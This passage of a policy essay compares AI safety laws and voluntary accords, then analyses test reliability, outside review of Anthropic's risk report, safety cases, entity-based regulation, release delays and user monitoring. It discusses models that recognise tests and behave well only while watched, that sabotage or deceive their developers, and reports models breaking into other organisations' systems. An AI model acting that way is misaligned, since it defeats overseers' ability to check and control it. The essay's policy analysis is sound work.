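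The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is narrower. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and most of its duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a "framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When these companies release a model, they must also summarize their assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Earlier California proposals would have required outside audits, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, but the final law does not.

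New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows California's law closely but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, instead of California's 15 days. It also creates an oversight office and divides the office's running costs among the large developers.

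The White House relies on a voluntary accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post in December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord "nonbinding".

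| Rules | Who tests | Who pays | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer, and the Commission if it chooses | The developer pays for its own tests | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and limits on sale |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, under its own framework | The developer | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
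| New York's RAISE Act | The developer, under its own framework | The developer, plus a share of the oversight office's costs | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| White House accord | The developer and auditors it hires | The developer | No legal penalty |

For a company with yearly revenue of €10 billion, the largest European fine would be €300 million. In California, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, so it would not deter a company that expected to gain more than that by breaking the rules.

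The two state laws also do not require developers to keep a model off the market if it does badly in a test. They penalize companies that fail to publish or report required information, make misleading statements or break their own frameworks. A developer may rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore lawfully release a model with alarming test results if its framework allowed this and it disclosed the results.

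Even the duty to report incidents has large gaps. Both laws cover a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, causes a catastrophe, or involves a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 without hurting anyone, so the companies would probably not have had to report those break-ins under either law. A law meant to catch dangers early should cover such near misses.

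California's law does give outsiders another way to learn about problems that no inspector would think to ask about, such as a skipped test. It bars developers from punishing employees responsible for safety who report a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to let those employees report it anonymously inside the company.

The state laws may not last. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an order by President Trump that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. In Congress, three major proposals would go further than the state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), but none had become law. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

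- The FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies.

### What a passed test shows

Approval would depend largely on tests, but a dangerous model can pass a good test. Suppose 2% of models have a dangerous trait, such as a tendency to sabotage their developer's work, and testers catch 70% of these with no false alarms. Out of 10,000 models, 200 have the trait, and 140 of those fail. The other 60 pass, along with all 9,800 harmless models, so 60 of the 9,860 models that pass, or about 0.6%, are dangerous.

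In general, if a share *p* of models has the trait and testers catch a share *s* of those, the share of passing models that has it is *p*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *ps*). The table shows how much this share depends on *p*.

| Models with the trait | Testers catch 70% | Testers catch 90% | Testers catch 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 11.4% | 4.1% | 0.4% |

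A second test that also caught 70% would reduce the 60 dangerous models to 18 if models that passed the first test were no more likely than others to pass the second. But a model may pass because it notices it is being tested and behaves well until the test is over. If 30 of the 60 could do this in any test, the second test would catch 21 of the other 30 and leave 39. More tests of the same kind would never bring the number below 30.

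Nobody knows the true value of *s*, since testers can't count the models they wrongly passed. They can plant a trait in some models and see how often their colleagues find it, but a planted trait may be easier to find than one that arose unnoticed in training.

False alarms matter too. If the test also failed 5% of the harmless models, 490 of them would fail along with the 140 dangerous ones, so more than three quarters of the models that failed would be harmless. A failed test is therefore a better reason to examine a model more closely than to ban it permanently.

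### An outside opinion on Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the dangers from the company's own models, including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic judged the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment to be low, but it listed several weaknesses in its reasoning, including the possibility that models recognize tests more often than it believes.

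METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to how it had trained the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

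This makes the favourable verdict temporary. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do much damage, the next model needs a new safety argument. Tests of ability also become less useful as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the same document, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether models can automate AI research had become too easy to measure further progress.

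Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This supports the claim that outsiders cannot judge a developer's care from what it chooses to publish. However, the reviewers called their review "relatively lightweight" and worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

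METR had much more access for a second project, on how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models had been low in July. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

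Anthropic deserves credit for voluntarily inviting critics. But a company that can choose its reviewers and veto their findings could stop inviting them when the findings become embarrassing. A public inspector could read trade secrets without publishing them, and the company could not send the inspector away. California and New York partly address this by letting developers redact trade secrets from what they publish but requiring them to keep the full text for five years.

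### Making the developer argue that a model is safe

Regulators in several dangerous industries ask for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, propose the same for AI. A safety case has four parts:

- **Objectives:** what "safe enough" means for this system
- **Arguments:** why the system meets the objectives
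- **Evidence:** test results and other support for the arguments
- **Scope:** the conditions under which the arguments hold, such as who may use the system

Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe unless the developer convinces them otherwise. This reverses the usual position, in which critics have to find something wrong. It fits the duty not to harm, because the developer exposes others to the danger and usually knows the most about it.

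Safety cases spread after a series of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Companies had followed detailed design rules, which critics thought did not encourage them to consider the safety of a whole system. Some nuclear and rail regulators must now approve a company's safety case before the company may build or operate anything.

In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the objective is that the model has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Nobody could show that a model meets this objective by waiting for accidents. Even if the risk were about 0.3% a year, there would be a 5% chance of going 1,000 years without such an event. The developer in the sketch instead argues that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause one, and supports this with tests. METR gave much the same reason for considering Anthropic's risk low.

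Anthropic's report already resembles a safety case, since it supports its view of misalignment with eight numbered claims. METR's review shows how hard such a case would be to judge. The reviewers accepted the conclusion as a best guess but thought the argument was far from adequate to justify confidence in it. Whether a regulator passed the models would therefore depend on how confident it had to be, so a law that requires safety cases must specify the level of confidence required.

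Critics also say safety cases give false assurance, because a good one is very difficult to write or check. Buhl and colleagues concede there is little evidence of how well safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. A safety case usually costs a developer more than following a fixed rule, and it requires the regulator to use judgement, which may lead to favours for powerful companies. But fixed rules can soon go out of date, and a developer may have no reason to do more than they require.

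Schuett and colleagues recommend that regulators start mostly with broad principles, supervise closely how companies apply them, and add detailed rules as they learn which precautions work. Broad principles can draw political objections. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes the governor's complaint that the first version of the RAISE Act imposed wide obligations "without adequate specificity". A safety case can reduce uncertainty about what the principles require if the regulator publishes examples of arguments it would accept.

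### Regulating companies instead of models

Laws that apply only to models above a certain size can miss dangerous ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024. It was better at coding and mathematics than many larger models but almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training calculations in a California bill that the governor vetoed soon after the release. Part of its ability came from the time it spent working on each question, which a training threshold does not count.

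The calculations used to develop a model are also hard to count. A developer may use one model to write training material for another, or restart a failed training run halfway through. Regulators would have to decide which of these calculations to include, and companies could arrange their work to stay just under the limit. A threshold based directly on dangerous abilities would be worse, because a company could avoid regulation by not looking for those abilities.

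Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate any company that spends more than, for example, $1 billion a year on developing advanced AI. This would cover dangers that do not come from a single model, such as a thief who steals a design secret, an employee who sabotages a safety system, or a company that combines two fairly harmless models into a dangerous system. They compare AI developers to banks, whose products can become risky overnight if the bank changes how it works, whereas a medicine seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

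This proposal fits the idea that the duty not to harm belongs to whoever creates the danger. A company is responsible for how it guards, uses and changes its models, as well as for what each model can do at release. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that a high spending threshold spares small companies and lets regulators concentrate on a few large ones.

A $1 billion spending threshold could miss a dangerous small company, such as one that cheaply copies a leading model or removes the safeguards from a free one. California's legislators acknowledged that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in future and require another law. Their present law covers developers that train a model with enough computation, and reserves the fullest duties for those with high revenue. Smaller developers of frontier models must still report serious incidents, but only large ones can be fined under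 the law.

The best reason to exempt small companies is that their models are usually less dangerous. A $5 million safety programme would take 1% of revenue at a company with $500 million a year, but 50% at a company with $10 million. That difference justifies giving small companies simpler forms or public help with testing, but they should still have to find out whether their model could help someone poison a city. A sensible law could regulate large companies as a whole and add a few duties for any company whose model has a particular dangerous ability.

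### Delaying a cure

Compulsory tests may also delay useful models. California's law delays very little, because a company may publish its assessments on the day it releases a model. A law that requires approval can delay a release by months, and during that time people may die of diseases that the model would have helped to cure.

A developer that holds back its own model for further tests only fails to aid these patients, but a regulator that forbids the release seems to do something worse. Hanser holds that preventing a rescue can be worse than allowing harm if the resources for the rescue belong to someone other than whoever prevents it. Here the model belongs to a developer willing to supply it. Pogge objects to drug patents on similar grounds.

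The answer depends on whether the developer was entitled to release the model. Suppose a police officer blocks the narrow road so that Foot's driver cannot run over the man stuck on it. The officer stops someone else from saving five people, but does not wrong the five, because the driver had no right to save them that way. Similarly, patients have no claim to a medicine that a company could supply only by exposing other people to a risk it had no right to impose.

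If the model is safe, the patients have a strong complaint, because a regulator who leaves the file unread for six months has kept them from a rescuer who was free to help. Regulators therefore have a strict duty to work quickly, to have enough staff and to block no more than the danger requires.

Even where blocking a model is permissible, the regulator has to count the harm from delaying it. Suppose the model would help to save 1,000 lives a year, and a six-month review would reduce the chance of an accident that kills 10 million people by 0.01 percentage points. The delay would lead to 500 deaths and prevent 1,000 expected deaths. If the deaths from the delay counted double, because the regulator had stopped a willing supplier, the harm would equal the benefit. If the review took 18 months and reduced the risk by the same amount, the delay would lead to 1,500 deaths and would be wrong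 even without the doubling.

A regulator can often avoid most of the deaths that delaying a model would cause. It could let medical researchers use the model under supervision during the review. If this preserved 80% of the benefit, the six-month delay would lead to 100 deaths instead of 500. The delay also causes fewer deaths if researchers can do the same work with a model that regulators have already approved.

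Regulators may still be too cautious, because the public will blame them for a disaster but seldom for a medicine that arrived late. They could correct for this by publishing an estimate of what people lose from each delay, just as developers would have to publish an estimate of the danger.

### Watching the users

Tests before release can't show everything people will do with a model, so developers also have to monitor how they use it. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that widely used AI systems require continuous monitoring, partly because attackers keep finding new ways around the safeguards. But monitoring can fail unnoticed. Anthropic reported that one of its classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests, had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed. Compulsory monitoring should therefore include regular checks that it works.

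Monitoring also takes away people's privacy. Suppose a model has 100 million users, of whom 100 want to attack somebody. A classifier flags 90 of the attackers and only 0.1% of everyone else, which is about 100,000 innocent people. If employees spent ten minutes reading each flagged user's conversations, they would need about 17,000 hours, roughly what eight people work in a year. A large company could easily afford this. The greater harm is to the innocent users, some of whom will have asked about an illness or a violent partner.

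Users' privacy matters more than the company's money because users did nothing to create the danger. The company may have to spend a great deal to keep its model from harming strangers, but it has less right to sacrifice its users' privacy. The best defence of monitoring is the one people give for airport bag searches, that everyone gives up a little privacy and is safer as a result. This defence works only if the search is limited. A developer could let software do the first check, have employees read only conversations that suggest a serious attack, and delete the rest soon afterwards. Reading everyone's conversations to catch people who cheat on their homework would be disproportionate.

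Monitoring a company's use of its own models raises far fewer of these problems. A model that writes code for its developer has no privacy to protect, and employees can expect their employer to keep records of their work, so internal monitoring can be much more thorough. It is also more urgent in one respect, because outsiders have no other way to find out what an unreleased model is doing.

### Who decides that a precaution costs too much?

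Every developer will reach a point where another test is not worth its cost. Suppose each of four rounds of testing costs $20 million but prevents less harm than the one before.

| Round | Expected harm it prevents | Required if harm counts at its ordinary value? | Required if harm the developer causes counts ten times as much? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $200 million | Yes | Yes |
| Second | $60 million | Yes | Yes |
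| Third | $5 million | No | Yes |
| Fourth | $1 million | No | No |

If testing counted as aid and the developer owed at most $30 million, it would have to pay only for the first round. Anyone who takes harm seriously would therefore require some testing, and the dispute is mostly about the later rounds. Real developers don't know the figures in the second column, so the answer depends heavily on who estimates them.

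The developer usually has the best information, but it also has an interest in concluding that it has done enough. An industry's habits are not a reliable guide either. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case about a tugboat that lost its cargo. The tug had no working radio receiver, and tugs commonly did not carry one. The court still found that carrying one was a reasonable precaution, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo. An AI developer could likewise be negligent for skipping a test that none of its competitors ran.

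Courts are independent, but they usually decide after the damage is done, when a neglected precaution looks more obvious than it did beforehand. A regulator can decide before then but may know less than the companies. Schuett and colleagues nevertheless think regulators are better at judging whether a company's precautions are adequate than at writing detailed rules. This suggests that the developer should propose precautions and explain why more would cost too much, a regulator should decide, and a court should hear appeals.

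Someone also has to decide what happens when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would have let the government block a model only if it could show a court an imminent risk of catastrophe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the draft "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

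Under such a bill, a company could release a model that nobody understood, because the government would have no proof that it was dangerous. A law that required a safety case would make the company wait until it could explain why the model was safe. The second rule is better for models that might kill thousands of people, because the people at risk did not choose the danger and can't inspect the model. For a model whose worst likely failure is a wrong restaurant booking, the government should have to show why the company needs to wait.
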